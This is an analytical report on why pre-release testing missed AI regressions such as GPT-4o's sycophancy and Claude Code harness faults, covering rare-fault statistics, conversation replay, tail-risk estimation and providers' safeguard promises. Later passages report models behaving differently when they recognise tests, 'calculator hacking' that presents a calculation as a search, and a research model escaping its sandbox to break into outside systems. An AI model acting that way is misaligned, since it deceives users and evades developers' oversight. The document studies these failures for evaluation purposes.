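*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured reporting delays in the AI Incident Database. The mean delay was 170 days for self-driving vehicle incidents, and the median was one day for deepfakes after 2021. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a few very late reports can greatly raise a mean without moving a median, but they do show that reporting speed depends heavily on the kind of incident.

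The same researchers compared the press-based AI Incident Database with a compulsory record. California requires companies testing self-driving vehicles to report collisions within ten days. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, and the database recorded at most four incidents. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.123 (1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together), and allowing for late reports hardly raised it.

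The number of articles the AI Incident Database lists for an incident is a poor guide to how important the incident was. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that one energetic volunteer often submits most of the articles for an incident. It also described a conversation with a submitter who stopped when new articles added nothing or when they ran out of time.

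## Why did pre-release checks miss what users saw within days?

Most of the confirmed regressions got past pre-release checks because the tests measured something else, used a different build or were never run. Sample size was the main obstacle in only a few cases.

One regression can have several causes, so some cases appear more than once in the table. The table omits Claude Code's lower default effort because Anthropic's tests did show the drawback and the company accepted it.

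| What went wrong | Case | Would a larger test of the same kind have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested for the behaviour | GPT-4o, April 2025: no required test measured sycophancy | No |
| The metric rewarded the fault | GPT-4o: users in the A/B test liked the flattering version | No, it would have strengthened the wrong result |
| Changes passed alone but failed together | GPT-4o's training changes; the Claude Code word limit, which did its damage alongside other prompt edits | Only if it tested the combination for the right behaviour |
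| The tested build was not the public one | Claude Code's lost reasoning: many staff used a different build | No |
| The fault needed a long or resumed session | Claude Code's lost reasoning: it began after an hour's pause | No |
| Somebody bypassed the review | Grok, May 2025 | No |
| Managers overruled a warning | GPT-4o: expert testers found the model slightly off | No |
| The fault was too rare or too small for the test | Claude's misrouting, while it affected 0.8% of requests | Yes, if test requests took the same route as customers' requests |

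Four rows of the table are about the GPT-4o update, and their causes are connected. There was no sycophancy test and the A/B result was misleading, so the testers had no numbers to support their doubts.

Combinations of changes are hard to test because there are so many. Ten small adjustments can form 45 pairs and more than 1,000 combinations in all. Evaluating the final mixture, as OpenAI did, catches a fault only if at least one test is sensitive to it. Claude's compiler bug of August 2025 also came from an interaction. Engineers had removed a workaround without knowing that it hid a second bug.

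Ordinary software tests take little compute and run on every change, but they are poorly suited to catching faults in a harness. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept one model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, on the same 50 bug-fixing tasks, twice each. The 3,500 runs took several weeks. The share of tasks solved did not improve significantly across releases, and later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. The study also traced individual drops in quality to particular code changes, all of which had passed the project's automated checks. A unit test can check that a function shortens the conversation history as intended, but not whether the model works worse with the shorter history.

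The harness changes that went wrong most often were to the code that communicates with the model and the code that manages its context. Anthropic found the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning in the same area, where context management meets the API and extended thinking. However, the study covers only one harness with one model, and 50 tasks run twice can reveal only large differences between consecutive releases.

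### The arithmetic of rare faults

If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of conversations, *n* independent test conversations will all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one shows it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a fault in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%, chance of showing it. If the product handles 10 million conversations a day, users will run into the fault about 1,000 times on the first day.

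| Fault appears in | Chance that 1,000 test prompts show it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance | Cases among 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | 300 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 300,000 | 100 |

The formula assumes that the test prompts resemble real conversations. If they do not, the fault may have no chance of appearing in the test, however many prompts are run. The bug that deleted Claude Code's reasoning could not appear in any test without an hour's pause.

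Testers also have to recognise a faulty answer when a test produces one. Suppose a fault appears in 1 in 10,000 conversations and an automated grader wrongly flags 1 good answer in 1,000. In 100,000 test conversations, the grader will flag about ten real cases and 100 false ones, and somebody has to read all 110 to find the ten. A cautious tester would want to see several real cases before delaying a launch.

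The sycophantic GPT-4o flattered users often enough that a few hundred well-chosen prompts would have revealed the problem if anyone had scored the answers for it, so rarity does not explain its release. Rarity may better explain why checks missed the replies that endorsed delusions, which depended on what a user had written, but nobody has published how often those occurred.

### The arithmetic of small drops

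A fault can also affect many answers slightly. Suppose the old version of a coding agent solves 70% of tasks and the new one 67%. Testers usually accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of finding a real one (the power). The number of tasks each version must attempt is then approximately

(1.96 + 0.842)² × [0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33] ÷ 0.03² ≈ 3,760.

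The constants 1.96 and 0.842 come from the two chosen risks, and the bracketed term measures how much pass rates vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the drop, so halving the drop roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed.

| Pass rate falls from 70% to | Tasks needed per version |
|---|---|
| 60% | 350 |
| 65% | 1,370 |
| 67% | 3,760 |
| 69% | 33,300 |

MarginLab's daily tracker paid $2 to $3 a task. At that rate, comparing two versions that score 70% and 67% would cost between $15,000 and $23,000. A provider pays less than API prices for its own model and can reuse the old version's results, so a large company could afford this before a major launch. The expense is harder to justify for every small edit. The five open-source harness projects that Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week.

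Testers can reduce the number of tasks they need by giving both versions the same ones, because only tasks whose results change then provide evidence of a difference. If one task in ten changes, with 6.5% of tasks newly failing and 3.5% newly solved, about 870 tasks are enough to detect the same three-point drop. But coding agents often give different results on the same task even when nothing has changed. In Stet's rerun of 21 tasks on GPT-5.5, six changed status on one measure. At that rate, the number of tasks needed rises back to about 2,500.

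Adding more kinds of tests also makes false alarms more likely. A company that runs 20 independent evaluations, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one on an update that made nothing worse. Staff can demand stronger evidence before reacting, but they will then miss more small drops in performance. Otherwise, they will get used to explaining alarms away.

An A/B test at a large provider has plenty of data. If 1% of 10 million daily conversations go to the new version, that is 100,000 conversations, enough to detect a change of about 0.6 percentage points in ratings in a day when compared with an equally large control group. The size of OpenAI's A/B test is unknown, but ten times as many users would not have made its result more useful, because it measured their approval. OpenAI conceded that its A/B tests lacked the signals to show how sycophantic the model was.

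### Why users can still notice

No individual user could detect a uniform fall in an agent's success rate from 70% to 67%. Someone who gives the agent ten tasks a day would see about one extra failure every three days, which is well within normal variation. Users notice real faults because those faults are seldom uniform.

Suppose the same three-point average drop comes entirely from one user in twenty, whose pass rate falls from 70% to 10% while everyone else's stays the same. An affected user with ten tasks a day goes from about seven successes to one. At the old pass rate, a day with at most one success would happen by chance about once in 7,000 days, so that user can reasonably suspect a problem by the end of the day. A company that looks only at the average still needs thousands of tasks to detect the drop. Two real regressions were uneven in this way: Claude's serving faults, because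 routing was sticky, and the lost reasoning in Claude Code, because only people who returned to old sessions triggered it.

Regular users can also compare versions better than they may realise. A programmer who asks for the same kind of change to the same code every morning, and judges the results by roughly the same standard, is comparing versions much as a tester does by giving both the same tasks. The programmer knows the right answer, or at least what a competent attempt looks like, and sees the mistakes that the agent fixes before it finishes.

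Rare faults are more likely to appear in long sessions than in short tests. If something goes wrong once in every 1,000 tool calls, a benchmark task with 20 calls has a 2% chance of showing it, and a working session with 2,000 calls has an 86% chance. Few companies would build tests that run for a whole working day when they need results within hours, but their customers routinely run sessions that long.

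The same arithmetic also predicts false alarms. Among a million users with ten tasks a day each, about 140 will have that one-in-7,000 bad day each day by luck alone, and some of them will post about it. Users as a group are therefore very sensitive detectors, but it is hard to tell from their complaints whether the cause was a fault or bad luck. The first accurate complaint appears within days more often than agreement that it was accurate does.

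### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to make tests resemble use is to build them from use. OpenAI published a first version of such a method in December 2025 and a full study in 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed.
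2. Cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use AI graders to count the known kinds.
5. After release, count again in real conversations and compare the result with the forecast.

The study tested the simulation on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about the use of tools. For the nine kinds of forbidden content that both methods measure, it compared the forecasts with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which use real prompts that had previously caused trouble. Where the real rate changed by at least half between one model and the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the older tests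 did so in seven.

Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremist content. Every model had zero failures on the older tests in that category, so those tests could not show that extremist replies in real use rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Selecting the cases with large changes makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because nobody knows before release which rates will change. Over all 27 comparisons, the score was 20 to 16. On the exact rates for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. It did better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, and large changes are the ones that matter for catching a regression.

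Not all of the forecasts were made before release, either. OpenAI registered predictions for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the method and registered new predictions on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The March forecasts had beaten the older tests by a margin that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.13). After the improvements and some later corrections, the *p*-value was 0.047.

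| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

Emotional reliance is the tracked category closest to what went wrong with GPT-4o. The team forecast a slight fall in its rate, but the real rate rose about two and a half times. The largest forecast error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. According to the paper, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the real environment.

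OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of 1.5-fold in its predicted rates, and a lower limit of about one case in 200,000 messages on the rates it can estimate. A new kind of misbehaviour must be more common than that to be discovered. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would recognise a new type once it had appeared ten times, and calculated that an audit of about 700,000 conversations could reliably find only types that occur at least once in 35,000 conversations.

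Replay also makes tests harder for models to recognise. When the researchers showed GPT-5.2 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of the conventional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test could pass the checks and then behave worse with users. There is no evidence of this in any of the known regressions, however, and the ordinary causes explain them well enough.

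### What replay would and would not have caught

Replaying ordinary ChatGPT conversations through the April 2025 GPT-4o would very probably have produced flattering answers, and a reviewer comparing them with the old model's answers would almost certainly have noticed the change in tone. OpenAI's expert testers had already sensed that change without a replay, but a replay would have given them a number to weigh against the A/B result, which might have changed the decision to release the update.

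OpenAI's test would not have caught most of the faults at Anthropic. The candidate model wrote its replies through a different pipeline from the one that served customers, so the test would have bypassed a load balancer that sent requests to the wrong machines. It would also have missed the lost reasoning in Claude Code, because the test gives the model an intact conversation, and the fault was in the harness that was supposed to keep the conversation intact. The study's ChatGPT data also excluded business accounts, API traffic, Codex and conversations with attached files.

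Coding agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files, servers and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate the results of tool calls, working with about 120,000 coding sessions of OpenAI employees. With no extra help for the second model, an AI judge mistook the simulated sessions for real ones 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the second model also had the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A rate of 50% would mean the judge could not tell the difference. The approach therefore seems promising for catching harness regressions too, provided that the company replays sessions through the harness it is about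 to ship.

Outsiders can't see recent private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on 100,000 of its conversations per model were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

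### Forecasting faults that a small test did not show

Replaying a million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million. Other researchers have tried to estimate how often such failures occur from small tests, by asking the same question many times. A model that refuses a dangerous request may comply on the thousandth attempt, and testers can estimate the probability of that even when every answer they have read was harmless.

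In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each question in a small test would draw a harmful answer. They found that the highest probabilities rise in a regular pattern as the number of questions grows. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 questions draws a harmful answer once in a million attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in questions, the riskiest of 10,000 will draw a harmful answer about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60. A test of 1,000 questions that produces no harmful answers can therefore still indicate that some would appear with 100,000 questions.

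The researchers fitted this line to the ten riskiest questions in each test, all of them requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk in 86% of cases. That margin is wide, but for a release decision it can matter more whether the forecast is too low. In their tests of the single riskiest question, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, against 72% for a simpler statistical model. With ten data points, the line is sensitive to chance, and the method assumes that the test questions come from the same mix as real ones.

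Measuring how likely a harmful answer is to each question by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five small open models 313 harmful questions 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but it gave at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts to 74% of them.

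To reduce the number of samples needed, the researchers alter the model's internal activations so that it misbehaves often, sample from this altered copy, and correct for the alteration. If the copy gives a bad answer 10% of the time and the real model is about 1,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, then 500 samples contain about 50 bad answers, and the estimated rate for the real model is 10% ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the real model directly would take tens of thousands of samples to estimate the same rate. The researchers needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with direct sampling, and the method also worked for rates of sycophancy and hallucination.

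A provider could use this method on its own models before a release, but outsiders could not use it on ChatGPT or Claude because it requires access to the model's internals. Even innocent rewording of a question changed the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise figure for one wording is little help in predicting the probability for another. Both methods also require someone to have named the behaviour in advance.

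### Watching the product after release

If some faults will always get past pre-release checks, the provider can at least notice them sooner. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this task as change-point detection, a problem statisticians have studied since the 1950s. The provider chooses a score, measures how it normally varies, and applies a rule that raises an alarm when the score departs from normal and stays there. A more sensitive rule detects real changes sooner but raises more false alarms.

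A provider can make false alarms much rarer with little extra delay in catching a real drop. Suppose it runs 1,000 test tasks a day through its live product, with a normal pass rate of 70%, and wants to catch a fall to 67%. It can use a cumulative-sum rule, which adds up the evidence for a drop after every task and resets to zero whenever the total turns negative. If the provider tolerates one false alarm every 100 days, the rule will catch the drop after about two days on average. Reducing false alarms to one every 1,000 days adds only about a day. These figures optimistically assume that the normal rate is known exactly and that nothing else moves it. In OpenAI's replay study, the median rate of misbehaviour varied more within the life of one model than between one model and the next, possibly because the company kept adjusting the system prompt.

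*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a cheap way to detect that a model has changed, though it does not measure quality. The method uses prompts for which two next tokens are tied as the most likely. At the lowest temperature, the model's output varies between the two, and almost any change to its weights breaks the tie and stops the variation. The researchers found such prompts by sending random short inputs three times each and keeping those that drew different answers. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and saw eight lasting changes. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of them, the replacement of one Mistral model with another.

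Chauvin and colleagues suggest that providers also run their log-probability method on live systems. This might have helped catch Claude's misrouted requests, though not early. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, there was about a one-in-six chance that any of 24 readings would reach a wrong server. In the worst hour, when 16% were misrouted, about four of the 24 would have reached one.

OpenAI has also looked for problems it had not defined in advance. A post on its alignment blog describes using AI judges to search past conversations for places where the user's mood worsened, then assess whether ChatGPT might have caused the change. The company uses mood only to choose which conversations to inspect and does not train on it, which is a sensible precaution after GPT-4o's failure in April 2025. However, the method is poorly suited to catching the flattery seen in GPT-4o, because flattery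 tends to improve the user's mood.

### The faults that checks did stop

Providers can fairly object that the public record contains only failures. Suppose a company ships five releases a week, or 260 a year, one in ten would have a serious fault without checks, and the checks stop nine in ten of those faults. The checks would then stop about 23 faults a year that outsiders never learn of, while two or three would reach users. Providers in this record have had confirmed public failures at roughly that rate, so the record is compatible with checks that nearly always work.

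The regressions that users caught are equally compatible with good pre-release checks and much worse ones, and no major provider publishes how many regressions its checks stopped. OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that its replay method had already informed mitigations and release decisions, but not how many releases it had delayed or changed. Its one worked example of a discovery, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, is retrospective, since the audit did not exist before that release but would have found the behaviour if it had. OpenAI also discarded many candidates for the April 2025 update, but the one it released was sycophantic, and discarding a weak candidate is not quite the same as stopping a regression.

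A rare published count comes from a much smaller setting, a pilot of *AgentEval* (2026), a tool that grades each step of an agent's work as well as the final result. The tool flagged 23 possible regressions, of which eight were genuine, 12 were borderline and three were false alarms. In one of the genuine cases, a reworded prompt had made a customer-service agent worse at looking up accounts, and the team reversed the change within hours. The share of useful alarms is 35% if only the genuine ones count and 87% if the borderline ones do too. The count doesn't include regressions the tool missed in the pilot. In simulated updates, where the researchers knew the right answers, the tool found 94% of the regressions.

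Pre-release checks can also find a problem without stopping it from reaching users. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI replayed coding sessions and predicted that the model would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most of the tracked categories, and the company released it. The rates may have been low enough to accept, and the model was better in other ways. But a provider that counted every such finding as a fault its checks had caught would overstate how many problems the checks stopped.

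The objection is also weaker against some causes than others. Good checks may well stop most broken builds and obvious collapses in test scores, but that doesn't show they would catch a fault that appears only after an hour's pause, if no test pauses that long. For an outsider to judge the checks, a company would have to publish both the faults it stopped and the ones it missed, sorted by cause. For example, if it stopped 27 faults and missed three, the catch rate would be 90%, and if all three appeared only in long sessions, the company would know to test long sessions next.

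## Have the promised safeguards shortened the delay?

Companies mostly admitted faults sooner after promising new safeguards, but there is little evidence that they detected the faults sooner. xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic made five sets of such promises between May 2025 and April 2026.

| Who promised, and when | Main promises | Next known fault |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2 May 2025 | Behaviour problems can block a launch; sycophancy tests; opt-in early testing; notice of even small updates | GPT-5's broken model switcher, 7 August 2025 |
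| xAI, 15 May 2025 | Published prompts; extra review; round-the-clock monitoring | Grok's prompt change, about 6 July 2025 |
| Anthropic, 17 September 2025 | More sensitive evaluations; continuous quality checks on live systems; better tools for tracing complaints | Claude Code's harness fault, 26 January 2026 |
| OpenAI's Codex team, 31 October 2025 | A permanent team for real-world performance; more and better feedback | Codex with GPT-5.5, about 14 May 2026 |
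| Anthropic, 23 April 2026 | More staff on the public build; tests for every prompt change; waiting periods and gradual rollouts | None among the dated cases |

A fairer test of a promised safeguard is whether it covered the part of the product that broke, and whether anyone noticed the problem faster than last time. A new fault doesn't show that the safeguard failed, because these companies change their products every week and the fault may be of a kind the promise never covered.

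### xAI: seven weeks to the next fault

xAI said it would put every Grok system prompt on GitHub, where anyone could read and comment on it, and add review steps so that staff could not change a prompt without approval. According to BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*, the monitoring team was meant to respond to bad answers that the automatic systems had missed.

Publishing the prompts helped outsiders. In May they had to infer that somebody had tampered with Grok's instructions, whereas in July they could read the new "politically incorrect" line. But the line stayed live for two days while people were reading it. The published prompts were probably less useful for catching the second July fault, because code added old instructions to the prompt before it reached Grok. Someone who checked only the published file would not have seen those instructions.

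It is hard to say whether the extra review failed. It was meant to stop an employee from acting alone, as one had in May. xAI wanted the July prompt change, so a reviewer had no reason to block it as unauthorized, and the company has not said whether anyone reviewed the code change.

The monitoring has the weakest record. July's faulty code ran for 16 hours, including a whole night, when a round-the-clock team should make the most difference. By xAI's account, its staff noticed bad answers the next morning, so the team may have spotted the problem before the public outcry but been slow to act. The company's first public statement came 17 hours after the change, compared with 39 hours in May. That is an improvement, though it was also much harder to stay silent about a bot praising Hitler.

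### OpenAI after the flattery

In its second explanation of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception, even if its only evidence was a proxy measurement or testers' impressions, and even if the A/B test looked good. It also promised to announce small updates to ChatGPT's models before people complained and to list their known limitations.

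GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, with an automatic switcher in ChatGPT that chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length. The next day Altman wrote on X that the switcher had been broken for part of launch day, making GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. The acknowledgement took about a day, as it had with GPT-4o in April. The episode is weak evidence of whether the May promises shortened the delay, because they concerned how a model behaves and this fault was in the system that picks the model. The fault also occurred during a heavily publicised launch, when millions of people were trying the product and staff were presumably watching closely.

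Sycophancy is a better test. According to OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5, prompts designed to provoke sycophantic replies did so 14.5% of the time with GPT-4o and under 6% of the time with GPT-5. The system card reports a preliminary measurement on real conversations, in which GPT-5 was sycophantic 69% less often with free users and 75% less often with paying users than the latest GPT-4o. The two measurements roughly agree, but both are OpenAI's own.

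A week after GPT-5 launched, many users were complaining that it was cold. On 15 August OpenAI announced on X that it was making the model warmer, called the changes subtle, and reported that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In April it had made a similar adjustment to a model's personality without announcing it beforehand or requiring a test for sycophancy, so the August update is the clearest case of a company doing what it had promised. It shows that OpenAI closed the particular gap that let the April update through, but not how fast the company would catch a behaviour it had not thought to test. OpenAI's replay study later forecast a slight fall in emotional reliance for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate more than doubled.

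Outsiders can hardly check the other promises. OpenAI planned the opt-in "alpha" phase only for "some cases", so it could skip the phase for any given update without breaking its promise. Outsiders also can't see when OpenAI blocks a launch because of testers' doubts. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 after forecasting that it would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most tracked categories. This doesn't necessarily break its promise, which was to treat behaviour as a reason to block a launch, not to block every launch that made some behaviour worse. The promise would be easier to judge if OpenAI had published its thresholds for blocking a launch.

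### Anthropic's first set of promises

After the Claude serving faults of 2025, Anthropic promised evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* and InfoQ also reported a promise of better debugging tools. According to InfoQ, these would let engineers investigate complaints without sacrificing users' privacy.

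Some evidence suggests that the checks on live systems worked. When complaints about Claude Code arrived in the spring of 2026, Anthropic was "able to immediately confirm" that its API and the software running its models were unaffected. In 2025, it had needed weeks to find what was wrong there. Anthropic hasn't explained how it ruled out a problem there in 2026, but continuous evaluations would be the obvious way.

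However, Anthropic had written its promises for the kind of fault it had just suffered, and the 2026 faults were in the harness, where a check on the API would not find them. Its engineers could quickly rule out parts of the system, but they still took more than a week to find and confirm the caching bug.

The repair times don't clearly show whether the safeguards shortened the delay. In 2025 the five repairs with known dates came 3, 8, 9, 17 and 30 days after the faults went live, a median of 9 days. Between January and April 2026 Anthropic undid four faulty changes after 2, 4, 15 and 34 days, a median of 9.5. The 34-day case was the lower default effort, a decision the company reconsidered rather than a bug. Without it, the 2026 median is 4 days, so whether repairs became about twice as fast or stayed the same depends on whether that case counts. The 2025 figures also include two pairs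 of repairs to the same underlying fault, so the five repair times are not all independent.

Acknowledgement came only six days sooner in 2026. Customers waited 28 days for a statement about the lost reasoning, compared with 34 days for one about the misrouted requests in 2025.

### Would the April 2026 promises have worked?

The promises of 23 April are more specific, which makes it possible to check them against the faults that prompted them.

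Running a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt would probably have caught the word limit, since one of the evaluations Anthropic ran afterwards showed a 3% drop. Someone would still have had to treat that drop, on one test among many, as serious. Anthropic also told its engineers to restrict any instruction written for one model to that model. Under that rule, the word limit would have applied only to Opus 4.7, the overly verbose model, and people using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 would not have noticed anything.

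Having more staff use the exact public build is sensible, but it might not have exposed the lost reasoning, which was hard to see even in that build. The improved code review looks more promising for catching that bug, because Anthropic is giving its automated reviewer the additional code repositories that Opus 4.7 needed to find it.

The waiting periods, which Anthropic calls "soak periods", and gradual rollouts apply to "any change that could trade off against intelligence", so someone has to decide which changes qualify. The caching change was meant to make returning to an old session cheaper, and its author might not have put it in that category. Waiting also helps only if the tests can detect the fault. Anthropic had tested the word limit internally for several weeks before it went live.

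Gradual rollouts can delay detection. A fault that would draw 200 extra complaints a day in a full release draws only 10 when Anthropic gives the change to 5% of users, and so few could take about 16 days to stand out. Five per cent of users for 16 days is as much exposure as all users for 0.8 days, so the slow rollout would spare customers almost no exposure compared with a full release that the company reversed after one day. Gradual rollouts work much better if the company compares the 5% with everyone else, because the complaints that both groups share largely cancel out. Claude's misrouting, which affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests for more than three weeks, resembled a gradual rollout without that comparison.

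Anthropic also opened an X account, @ClaudeDevs, to explain product decisions, and said it would post the same updates in central GitHub threads. This addresses the complaint on Hacker News that staff had left their most useful finding off the GitHub issue where affected customers would look for it.

The latest confirmed Anthropic fault among the dated cases ended on 20 April 2026. If faults had kept occurring at random at the earlier rate of about one every three months, a gap of seven and a half months would happen by chance about one time in twelve, which is mildly encouraging. But outsiders knew the dates of the earlier faults only because Anthropic published them, so a fault it fixed without comment would look the same as no fault.

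### Codex: a faster response and a shorter explanation

The Codex team's response offers the best evidence of a shorter delay. In autumn 2025 the team announced its investigation 39 days after GPT-5-Codex came out. In May 2026 Sottiaux acknowledged the complaints 22 days after GPT-5.5 came out. If his estimate of when the faults began is right, that was within about a day of their start.

The permanent team and the feedback command that Tibo described in October may explain the difference, but the two episodes involved different kinds of problems. The first was a slow accumulation of small faults and changing habits, while the second apparently involved two distinct new faults, which even the 2025 team might have found quickly.

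OpenAI explained much less the second time and published nothing like its October report. That fits poorly with the spirit of its promise to communicate more about updates, although the promise concerned the models in ChatGPT.

As one safeguard, all OpenAI employees moved in October to the same Codex setup as outside customers, but the plan required this only until the team considered the investigation resolved. It is unknown whether employees were still on that setup in May 2026.

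### Do OpenAI's new review rules cover regressions?

OpenAI tightened its rules during 2026 for a different reason. In July a research model escaped its isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) had already published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. The framework explains how the company's practices fit new legislation in California and the EU, and it draws on existing rules for the most serious risks, which do not include a coding agent becoming careless.

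The rules of 18 November, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, come closer. They divide a model's life into research, staff use and public release, and the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the tests that precede staff use. Some look for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and others replay records of internal Codex sessions to measure how the model tends to behave. Employees then try the model in their real work, and OpenAI considers what they learn when deciding whether to release it. Before a public release, OpenAI also reviews the monitoring warnings from staff use to see whether the model's underlying behaviour has shifted.

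These steps could catch some regressions. A model as sycophantic as the April 2025 GPT-4o arguably counts as misaligned, because flattering people violated OpenAI's own Model Spec, and staff use followed by a formal review gives testers a way to raise doubts like those about GPT-4o. But the review concentrates on misuse and on models acting against their developers' intentions, and it is triggered when a model moves from one stage to the next. Most of the confirmed faults of 2025 and 2026 came from other kinds of changes, such as edits to a released product's system prompt, new defaults or changes to load balancing, and the rules as described would not have required a review of them.

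The same rules show how quickly a company can detect a problem when it knows exactly what to look for. On 20 September an agent in training used a fault in the network's address system to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Software can recognise forbidden internet access with near certainty, but nobody has an equally clear signal that a chatbot has become slightly worse at its job. Even when the signal was clear, on 20 September, most of the delay came after the alarm, while people decided what to do.

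More testing will also help less if models behave differently in tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose substantially raised its score if the stated purpose was right and lowered it if the purpose was wrong. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest gaps between test and real behaviour.

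Tests can miss a regression when the gap between test results and real use changes between versions. As an invented example, suppose an old model handles 80% of such situations correctly in tests and 92% in real use, and its successor, which is better at guessing what a test is for, scores 86% and 88%. The tests would show an improvement of six points while customers got a model that was four points worse. OpenAI is starting to track the gap directly. Its *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists simulated deployment among the company's regular methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and deliberate attempts to expose bad behaviour.

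Outsiders may soon learn more about how good the tests are. On 13 November the research organisation Transluce announced that its staff would spend six weeks inside OpenAI reviewing the company's alignment evaluations, and would report to both the public and the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) among the behaviours it will examine. The pilot covers evaluations of post-trained models, so it is unlikely to reveal how OpenAI checks the harness, servers or prompts of live products.
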